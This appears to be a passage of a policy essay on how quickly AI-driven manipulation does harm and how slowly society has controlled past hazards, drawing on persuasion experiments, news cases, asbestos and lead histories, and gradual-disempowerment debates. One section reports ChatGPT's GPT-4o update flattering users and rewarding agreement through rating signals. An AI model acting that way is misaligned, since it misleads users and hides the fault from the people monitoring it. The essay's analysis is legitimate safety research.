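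The high estimates are probably too high for a campaign today. The Canadian figure comes from comparing stated intentions before and after a conversation, without a control group that had a neutral chat, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The formula also counts every gain as a vote taken from the leader. If the new votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would need to reach twice as many voters. Its opponents would also reply, and two equally persuasive campaigns with equal reach would roughly cancel out. None of these experiments can show this effect because participants heard only one side.

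Cost is less of an obstacle. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with AI costs $48–74, including the cost of getting their attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, persuading 12,500 voters would cost between $600,000 and $925,000. The paper still concludes that chatbots probably don't pose a substantial threat to democracies yet, because reaching people is so difficult, but that the risk will probably grow as more people use chatbots.

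Future effects could exceed the low estimates, since models have improved since Lin and colleagues' experiments and a campaign could talk to the same voter several times. Even 230 switched votes would overturn a lead of 400. But elections that close are rare, and the campaign would have to guess where one would occur.

### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label the week before the requirement took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with the same persuasive chatbot. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. Almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI, including 98–99%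 of those who saw no label.

A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to seeing such disclosures, and that the disclosures are accurate only if the company supplying them is honest. Someone running a secret influence campaign won't volunteer their chatbot's instructions, so this defence depends on regulators being able to audit those instructions.

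Labels also do little to make written messages less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans short messages about public policies, which moved their views by about 10 points whether or not the label named AI as the author. Even a more pointed warning may not reduce an AI's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to agree with them. Those who were explicitly warned about this thought the chatbot was less objective, but the warnings had little effect on how susceptible they were to its advice.

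*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is more encouraging about general warnings that people see before a conversation. A school or an electoral authority could give such a warning without the persuader's cooperation.

The European label may serve its own purpose, which is transparency, without shortening the response lag for manipulation at all.

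### Inoculation and boosters

Psychological inoculation is brief training that warns people about misinformation and shows them weakened examples of how it works. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the protection fades in five experiments with 11,759 people. The training was a text warning about the misleading claim that scientists disagree about the cause of climate change, a game covering six common misinformation techniques, or a video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the difference from an untrained group in standard deviations.

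| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44 |

The video started with the smallest effect but kept 78% of it for a month. However, Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that without a booster, the video's effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks, so its durability is uncertain. The best booster reminded people how the manipulation works. One that only reminded them of the threat added little, which fits the paper's broader finding that protection lasts about as long as people remember the training.

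Text training kept 38% of its effect after 29 days, almost the same share as AI persuasion kept after a month. The comparison is rough because the scales and subjects differ, but it suggests that the two effects last about equally long. The persuader still has an advantage in timing, because someone who took the training a month ago has little more than a third of the original protection when they meet a persuader whose effect is at full strength. Defenders would have to repeat the training, ideally shortly before an election.

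They can at least do so on a large scale. Similar videos have had more than 42 million views in Germany, and a short advertisement takes much less attention than a 14-minute political conversation. But views are weak evidence of learning. Maertens and colleagues also tested the training on misleading posts and a petition, not on a chatbot that answers objections. Training people to notice emotional language may do little against an AI that persuades with dozens of factual claims. In the contest with human persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

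## Cases in which manipulation or rumour did harm within hours or days

Most of the effect of one persuasive conversation fades within months, but a false belief can do damage much sooner. An investor who believes for five minutes that someone has bombed the White House may sell at a loss, and a rioter who injures someone can't undo the injury after reading a correction. In several well-documented cases, harm followed a message within days, although it is often hard to say how much of the harm the message caused.

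### Two false reports of explosions

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers using the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported two explosions in the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. Share prices fell within minutes. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, cites a Reuters estimate that the drop wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 p.m. that the report was false, and prices quickly recovered.

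A fake image of smoke beside the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, had a much smaller effect on 22 May 2023.

| | False AP tweet | Fake Pentagon image |
|---|---|---|
| First known message | 1:07 p.m. | About 8:42 a.m. |
| Fall in share prices | About 1% within minutes | 0.26%, four minutes after a prominent user shared it |
| Official correction | 1:12 p.m. | Just before 10:30 a.m. |
| Recovery | The same afternoon | After about ten minutes |

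*How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral* (Saliba, 2023) gives the time of the first post. If that time is Eastern, the correction took about an hour and three quarters. However, *Fake photo used in claim* (Kertscher) reports that local authorities debunked the story within 20 minutes. That figure is presumably measured from when larger accounts picked up the image. As with outbreaks, measuring from a later event makes the response look faster.

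The image may also have had no effect on the market. Snopes, a fact-checking site, says only that it may have had one. Share prices often move by a quarter of a percent on an ordinary morning. The 2013 case is much clearer, because the fall was larger and began straight after the tweet.

Both markets recovered, but people who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. Some of the sellers in 2013 were probably computer programs. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) quotes the media researcher Tero Karppi, who warned of unpredictable consequences when computers analyse what spreads on Twitter and act on it faster than people can respond. The correction came within five minutes, which is about as fast as a human organisation can manage, but this was too slow to prevent the fall.

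The $136.5 billion loss is close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04%, according to International Business Times' *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*. A dollar threshold therefore has to specify whether it counts losses before or after recovery.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

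Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after announcing losses. Because the losses were real, the case is evidence of how fast people act on alarming information, but not of the effects of lies.

Barr (2023) describes the run on Silicon Valley Bank in *Bank Oversight*, his testimony to the US Senate. On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and planned to raise capital. Talk of a run surged on social media, and on Thursday depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank failed on Friday. On Sunday, the US government guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which had also suffered a run. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found in its review that Silicon Valley Bank's managers had expected another $100 billion to leave on the Friday. Withdrawals over the two days would then have totalled $140 billion, at a bank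 that had about $211 billion in assets at the end of 2021.

Social media probably made the wider panic worse. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared American banks by their exposure on Twitter before the run. The most exposed third lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. The banks' losses on securities and their uninsured deposits did not explain the difference. But depositors at Silicon Valley Bank were unusually well connected offline, through the venture capital firms that funded them, and might have withdrawn their money nearly as fast without Twitter.

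Depositors got their money back, while shareholders lost their investments. The government could act over a weekend because it already had deposit insurance, a legal exception for emergencies and officials with the authority to invoke that exception. There is no comparable arrangement for responding to a false story about a candidate or a religious minority.

The bank's underlying weakness had developed slowly, and its supervisors had noticed much of it. Near the end of 2021, more than a year before the run, they reported six problems with how it managed liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals). They were still preparing to lower its rating for interest rate risk when it collapsed. The Federal Reserve's review calls this approach "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence. The bank had also grown past the $100 billion threshold for stricter supervision, but transition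 periods would have delayed the required stress test until 2024, three years after it crossed that threshold.

The run took a day, but there was more than a year in which to prevent it. A regulator that classed this harm as slow would have correctly described how the weakness developed but badly misjudged how fast the failure would happen.

### The Southport killings and the riots

On 29 July 2024, an attacker killed three children at a dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. Police arrested a 17-year-old, whom the press could not legally name because of his age. The same day, a website called Channel3 Now published an article giving him a false name, "Ali Al-Shakati". Other posts claimed that he was an asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. Posts linking to the article had almost two million views before Facebook and X removed them, according to figures from The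 Independent that Logically Facts (2024) cites.

Merseyside Police announced within about a day that the name was wrong, and had already said that the suspect was born in Cardiff. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* reports that the official information did little to slow the rumour. On the evening of 30 July, after a vigil for the victims, rioters gathered outside a mosque in the town. Channel3 Now published an apology and correction on the afternoon of 31 July, according to Middle East Eye. A court lifted the reporting restrictions on 1 August, and the press named the suspect as Axel Rudakubana. By then the disorder was spreading, and Full Fact's *UK riots fact checked* (2024) describes outbreaks across England and Northern Ireland.

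The correction failed partly because police could say that the name was false but could not give the true one for three days. The platforms also kept repeating the rumour. ISD's *From rumours to riots* includes a screenshot of TikTok suggesting "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" as a search about nine hours after the police denial.

It is less clear how far the false name caused the riots. Manzi and Rose (2025), in *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, write that the platforms' slow response "may have significantly contributed" to the violence, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Patrick Hurley, the local member of parliament, said that hundreds of people had come from outside the town, some because they believed the rumours and others because they wanted trouble and had helped to invent them. A faster correction might have kept the believers at home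 but would have made no difference to the others. The killings had also caused great anger, and some of the violence might have happened with a different rumour or none at all.

This case involved the most serious irreversible harm, because a correction does not help people who have already been hurt. It also fits the slow-harm assumption worst. The police, journalists and fact-checkers responded within a day or two, and the violence began within about 36 hours of the attack.

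### Fake audio before Slovakia's election

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a video appeared with a fake recording of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, discussing election fraud with a journalist. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructs how it spread that day.

| Time | Event |
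|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, shares it on Telegram |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| 15:45 | The news agency AFP begins to check it |
| About 16:00 | Slovak police warn of fake recordings made with AI |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the recording is fake |

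Facebook flagged the video the same day. The fact-check came about ten hours after the first public post, faster than the typical note on X at the time and more than a day before the polls opened. However, Slovak law barred the media from discussing election developments during a silence period before the vote. This limited how far journalists could spread the correction, but people could still forward the recording in private messages and chain emails.

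Robert Fico's pro-Russian party won, and some commentators called the election the first that a deepfake had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reject this claim in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Šimečka's lead in the exit polls had been used to support the claim, but they suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. They also point to years of pro-Kremlin campaigning, sympathy for Russia and very low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation.

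The recording is also unlikely to have decided the election. Fico's party finished nearly 150,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's, so the recording would have had to switch about 75,000 votes to account for the lead. It had roughly 130,000 recorded views on Facebook and Instagram. Even if every view was by a different voter, more than half of them would have had to switch. At 7.2 percentage points, the largest effect in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, switching 75,000 votes would have taken about a million viewers. Views on other platforms and in private groups would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach a million.

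*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, but describes its analysis as speculative because data are lacking. To change the result through turnout, the recording would have had to bring out nearly 150,000 extra voters, rather than switch 75,000.

### Romania's annulled vote

The operation in Romania is better documented, but there is equally little evidence about its effect. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, was polling at about 1% a month before the presidential election, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*. On 24 November 2024 he won the first round with nearly 23% of the vote.

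The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, describes what happened next in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). On 2 December, after a recount, Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the result. Two days later, the government published intelligence reports about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the planned run-off, the court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technologies and AI to manipulate voters. Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan.

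Romania thus had a complete remedy and used it 12 days after the first round. But the operation itself was not quick. Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* describes a prosecutors' report that found more than 2,000 Facebook pages, along with fake news sites and channels on other platforms. The operators allegedly used them to build receptive audiences, which they then steered towards supporting Georgescu as polling day approached. Whether this counts as a fast harm depends on whether it is measured from the first page or from the first appeal for votes.

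Neither the court nor the prosecutors showed how many votes the operation changed. Political scientists interviewed by the journal also attribute the result to inequality, fear and anger at the established parties. Elena Lasconi, who came second, also ran against the establishment, which suggests that the anger went beyond Georgescu's supporters.

The operation could still have changed the result, even though the evidence that it had an effect is weak. Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, while Georgescu received more than two million. If the operation took just 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, an effect too small for any survey to detect, it changed who reached the run-off, even if nearly all of Georgescu's support was genuine.

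Courts find it harder to assess problems with a campaign than problems with a count. Officials can often work out how many votes a miscount affected, but not how many a video affected. The Venice Commission says that requiring proof of a changed result would be too strict, and that a court should annul an election only if there are genuine and objective doubts about the result. It also says that such decisions must not rest solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders could not check them.

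The reasons for the annulment are still disputed two years later. *Nicușor Dan* (Popescu, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Dan attributed it to undeclared campaign spending. He then clarified that Russia may well have tried to manipulate the election, but that the decision was not based directly on this (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026).

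The annulment also did harm. In a poll soon afterwards, 62% of Romanians called it a bad decision. Trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35% in July 2025 to about 28% in January 2026, when another poll found Georgescu to be the country's most trusted politician. Spending cuts and tax rises contributed to the discontent, so the annulment explains only part of it. Still, a country may not recover lost trust even if it reruns an election in six months.

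### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas, reinforced users' anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had to correct its own model later that month, whereas in the earlier cases outsiders had to notice and correct the harm.

According to OpenAI's later account, staff had concluded by Sunday 27 April, from user feedback and internal signals, that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night as a partial fix. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full response took about four days from release, and half of that time was spent detecting the problem.

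The tests before release had missed the fault. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people.

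This is reasonable evidence for relying on monitoring after release, at least with a hosted model. OpenAI found the problem within days and removed it for everyone. But around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so many were exposed even in a few days, and OpenAI could not undo decisions people made on the model's advice.

The fault was also easy to notice, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations on every subject and users posted absurd examples online. A model that misled a small group of people on one political issue would produce far fewer complaints. User ratings didn't warn OpenAI of the problem, because users had approved of the behaviour it needed to detect. Mowshowitz similarly objects that people who have been persuaded don't ask for a remedy. Four days is therefore probably close to the fastest that monitoring can work against manipulation.

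### How far the cases count against the slow-harm assumption

These cases show that manipulation can do harm quickly, but not how often it does, because people remember and investigate sudden, dramatic incidents. Thousands of false rumours circulate without causing a riot or moving a market, and nobody counts them. Gradual harms are also less likely to be recorded as cases, since they have no first message that a journalist can date precisely.

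These cases provide even less evidence about AI. The Associated Press hackers needed only a stolen account, the bank run began with a true announcement, and there is no sign that anyone needed AI to invent the false name in Southport. AI probably produced the Pentagon image and the Slovak recording, but the image did little harm and the recording probably changed few votes. A better model might make such messages more convincing or more numerous, but the speed in these cases came mostly from the people and computers that reacted to the messages.

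None of the cases reached the level of harm set in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost well over $1 billion, the threshold in OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework. If someone used a model to start a similar run with a false rumour, the harm could reach that threshold within two days.

Manipulation on a catastrophic scale could still be slow, because it would usually have to reach many more people, and more of them would have a chance to object. Among these cases, a chain of bank runs is the most plausible exception. Other banks showed signs of distress within days of the first failure, and the government stopped the panic with a guarantee rather than by changing people's minds about the banks.

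Where harm came quickly, the target was usually already vulnerable. Silicon Valley Bank depended on uninsured deposits, and many Slovaks expected election fraud before they heard the recording. A developer could therefore learn more by asking which targets are already vulnerable than by assigning a single speed of harm to all manipulation. Monitoring that takes four days is too slow for a bank that could fail in a day or an electorate about to vote.

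## Slow harms that society was late to control

A harm that builds up over decades leaves far more time to respond than a bank run does. If the slow-harm assumption is right, society can be expected to use that time to control the harm. But society took 50 to 100 years from the first credible warning to control asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco.

The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), in which specialists dated the early warnings about various hazards and described how people responded. A second volume (2013) added more cases. The rows on asbestos and lead below rely on two chapters from these volumes, Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* and Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

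| Hazard | First credible warning | Effective control | Gap | Estimated toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, a factory inspector's report | 1999, a complete ban | 101 years | 250,000–400,000 deaths across the EU, forecast in 1999 for the next 35 years |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922, a chemist's letter to the Public Health Service | 1976, when a court upheld national limits | 54 years | Lower intelligence among exposed children |
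| Tobacco, worldwide | 1950, studies linking smoking to lung cancer | 2005, when a global treaty took effect | 55 years | About 100 million deaths in the twentieth century |

More recent World Health Organization estimates attribute over 200,000 deaths a year to workplace asbestos, about 1.5 million to lead from all sources, and more than 7 million to tobacco.

The length of these gaps depends on the dates chosen. In 1898 the inspector Lucy Deane reported cases of lung injury and a medical inspector's finding that asbestos dust looked jagged under a microscope, which was good reason to investigate but not proof of harm. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Even counting from then, Britain took 35 years to ban it. Treating tobacco as controlled by 2005 is generous, given how many people still die from it.

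### What made the responses slow

Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. Suppose each year of exposure kills 1,000 people, all of them 40 years later. By the time the first victims die, another 40,000 people have already had a fatal dose, and an immediate ban would save none of them. The toll in the formula for steady harm becomes r × (L + 40) instead of r × L.

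The delay also made the evidence harder to interpret. Factories gradually became less dusty, so managers could blame any disease a study found on the worse conditions of decades earlier. Nobody could refute this for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". A London doctor offered the same reassurance to a government inquiry in 1906, and the inquiry didn't check it. One of the doctor's patients, however, had said that he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started.

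Britain introduced limits on asbestos dust in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and excluded insulation workers, who faced greater danger. The authorities brought two prosecutions in 37 years. A study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims, or about 1,200 for each year of delay.

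Lead was harder to notice because it harmed nearly everyone slightly. At a conference on leaded petrol in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that the fuel would be almost universal before the public noticed. A 1979 study by Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in children's milk teeth and found an average loss of about five IQ points. No parent could detect that loss in one child, but on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point fall in the average raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%.

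When everyone is exposed, researchers also have no unexposed people to compare the victims with. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, found lead in factory workers who didn't handle the additive, and later in Mexican villagers, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. But both groups had already been contaminated. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in a 1965 paper that typical levels of lead were far from natural. He and his colleagues eventually estimated that modern people contained about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

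Correcting Kehoe took so long partly because companies paid for the research. A government committee cleared leaded petrol in 1926 after a seven-month study, but urged the Public Health Service to fund long-term work. The service never did, and for 40 years the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and General Motors funded all the studies. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes how industry financed scientists willing to support it. Once independent evidence appeared, the government moved faster, issuing limits eight years after Patterson's paper. Tobacco companies also worked to keep the science unsettled, and an executive at one of them wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product".

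People also depended on these products. Asbestos provided jobs and cheap insulation, and smokers were addicted. Alcohol blends were an alternative to leaded petrol, and the US Navy found them about equally effective in 1933, but the lead additive's makers had little interest in selling them. General Motors turned against leaded petrol only after it had sold its share of the additive company Ethyl and needed catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet new pollution rules.

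Cutting the lead in petrol then worked quickly. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead going into American petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Most of the response lag for lead therefore came from detecting the harm and deciding to act. Asbestos deaths, by contrast, continue for decades after a ban.

### Quicker responses

The ozone treaty is the most famous success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, and rich countries had stopped almost all CFC production by 1996. Governments acted without waiting for a rise in skin cancer; British scientists had reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985, and instruments could track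 it from year to year.

Companies' incentives also differed between CFCs and leaded petrol. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support the treaty and could expect to sell the substitutes. It had earlier gone to court to stop limits on leaded petrol. One of its chemists told Needleman that DuPont wouldn't spend $100 million developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. Whether a replacement would be profitable probably mattered more than the strength of the health evidence.

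Road deaths are a less impressive success, since in most rich countries they kept rising until about 1970. But governments could at least see the problem, because a crash kills at once and police record where and how. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly compare vehicles with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and its maker's reputation suffers. Researchers still dispute what harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

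These histories can't show how often society fails to control slow harms in time. The European Environment Agency chose hazards with early warnings worth studying, and historians tend to write about famous disasters. If society had dealt promptly with 95 of 100 slow hazards, the other five would still fill a book, and few people would remember the 95. The histories also leave out warnings that proved false. They do show that slow harms don't always leave society enough time to respond, and they help identify the conditions in which this happens.

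### Accumulating risk

Some researchers argue that slow harms of this kind from AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk. In the second type, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until society collapses after an event it would otherwise have survived.

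Her example is set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left people distrustful and governments weak. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and false stories, which people already believe, hinder repairs. The manipulation makes the blackout harder to recover from, although it didn't cause it. A developer that assessed each risk separately could miss this effect.

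One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a shock could spread everywhere, but not why nobody could recover, and most economies did recover from Covid-19. Another objection is that such a process is too complex to predict. She answers that complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine. This is sensible, but she does not say what level of combined harm should count as critical.

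Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could worsen inequality, distrust and democratic decline, and consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh describes only feedback that makes matters worse, although people who are losing out usually organise. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. Resistance makes an uninterrupted decline into collapse less likely, but it does not guarantee control, and Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects that conflict over AI could itself be a major disruption.

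### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that requires no attack or power-seeking AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages then has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs.

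Each change makes the next one easier. Companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. Each step may look like progress because output rises and services improve, so people may never see an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change, which would leave society less time to develop "antibodies", meaning a shared understanding of new dangers such as addictive companions or skilful propaganda.

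Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. People would still own the companies and the capital even if they earned no wages, so he thinks it is more likely that a few people would hold most of the power. Those people could see the danger and would be few enough to coordinate. He also argues that because gradual disempowerment unfolds slowly, people will understand it better as it emerges and can respond then, with help from powerful AI. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work until later.

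When someone warns that people may lose economic power, a common reply is that the state will redistribute the money. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit calls this a shell game because it moves the burden to a government that is under similar pressure. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that the state will stay responsive, but it is a weaker answer to Davidson, who expects ordinary citizens to lose influence and doubts only that everybody would.

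These histories are relevant to his advice to wait. He writes that if everyone were losing power completely, everyone would have an enormous incentive to stop it. But people would be least able to act at that point. Before then, by his own account, a small group would most likely gain from the change, and the asbestos and lead companies show how long such a group can delay a response. His best reply is that reliable AI advisers could detect the problem far sooner than the scientists of 1925 could. That depends on who controls the advisers and whether people believe them.

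### Delays that apply to manipulation and to chatbots

The harm from relying on a chatbot for advice, company or judgement is more like the harm from leaded petrol, which built up slowly and which society was late to control. It is different from the harm of being manipulated by a chatbot.

| Cause of delay | Manipulation | Reliance on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Late symptoms | Weak for one conversation, whose effect researchers can measure at once; stronger for distrust that builds up over years | Strong if people lose skills or friendships and notice only when they need them |
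| Diffuse victims | Strong, except when the campaign has a visible result such as a riot | Strong, since each person may lose only a little |
| Disputed causes | Strong, because opinions and votes have many causes | Strong, because lonely people may also seek out chatbots |
| Industry control of evidence | Strong for hosted models, whose developers hold the conversations | Strong for the same reason |
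| Dependence on the product | Weak for a campaign, which few people would miss | Strong, since users value the help and companies profit from it |

The outlook is better than it was for asbestos in two respects. Most of the opinion change from a single conversation fades within months, whereas asbestos fibres stay in the lungs. A developer can also alter a hosted model within days, as OpenAI did after users quickly noticed that an update had made its model flattering. Users may be slower to notice harmful reliance, because their satisfaction may be part of the problem. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, researchers will also have trouble finding a comparison group, just as Kehoe had trouble finding one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how common and how deep people's relationships with AI become. These records would be much more useful if they began before chatbot use was nearly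 universal.

### When the harm slows the response

Manipulation can impair the judgement people need to detect a harm and decide what to do about it, whereas asbestos dust damages the lungs and leaves that judgement intact. Manipulation can also make other harms worse, because a public that distrusts its experts and courts will respond more slowly to epidemics or bank failures.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that society would normally need L₀ years to control a manipulation campaign, and that each year of the campaign adds a years to the work still to be done. The response lag is then:

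L = L₀ / (1 − a)

If L₀ is four years and a is 0.25, society takes five years and four months to control the harm. If a is 0.5, it takes eight years, and a harm that doubles every year grows 256-fold in that time, compared with 16-fold in four years. If a reaches 1, each year adds as much work as people complete, so they never control the harm.

Nobody has measured *a*, and it could be negative. People who discover they have been manipulated may become angry and act sooner, like the British adults who favoured stronger penalties after seeing a chatbot's hidden instructions. But this reaction can begin only after somebody outside the campaign discovers the manipulation. With a hosted chatbot, the evidence is in the developer's conversation records, and outsiders may have as little access to it as they had to independent research on leaded petrol before 1965.

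## How long new AI capabilities stay scarce

Society had decades to respond to asbestos and leaded petrol, but it may have only months to respond to a new AI capability. At first, usually only one or two companies have the capability, and they can restrict who uses it and monitor how they use it. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, those restrictions make little difference. Much of the time society has to prepare falls between these two points.

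### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the spread to the falling cost of training. They express a model's performance in terms of the money spent on computing:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the amount of computation the money buys, which rises as chips get cheaper, and f_a is the performance developers get from that computation, which rises as algorithms get better. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. Together these trends cut costs about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

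As training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the "access effect"), and the same money buys a better model (the "performance effect"). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with an imaginary Capability X. The biggest spenders reach it first, then smaller companies, and eventually individuals. By then the biggest spenders have newer capabilities that nobody else has. Dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first at a few rich companies.

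If everyone had to train their own models, new capabilities would take years to spread. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, roughly what GPT-4 reportedly cost. If the cost falls 3.6-fold a year, someone with $1 million would have to wait more than three and a half years to train an equivalent. But they can download one as soon as a single well-funded company with the capability publishes its model's weights.

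The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending barely improved them. Persuasion may have a ceiling too, since one conversation can presumably change someone's mind only so much. If so, defenders can't count on having a much better model than the manipulators.

### The adaptation buffer

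In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". She argues against trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. A government that wants to control the most advanced models can watch the few largest computing clusters. To stop anyone from getting AI help making smallpox, though, it would have to control a fixed level of capability. Reaching that level takes less computing power every year, so the government would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

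Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons required less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even with uranium as a physical bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

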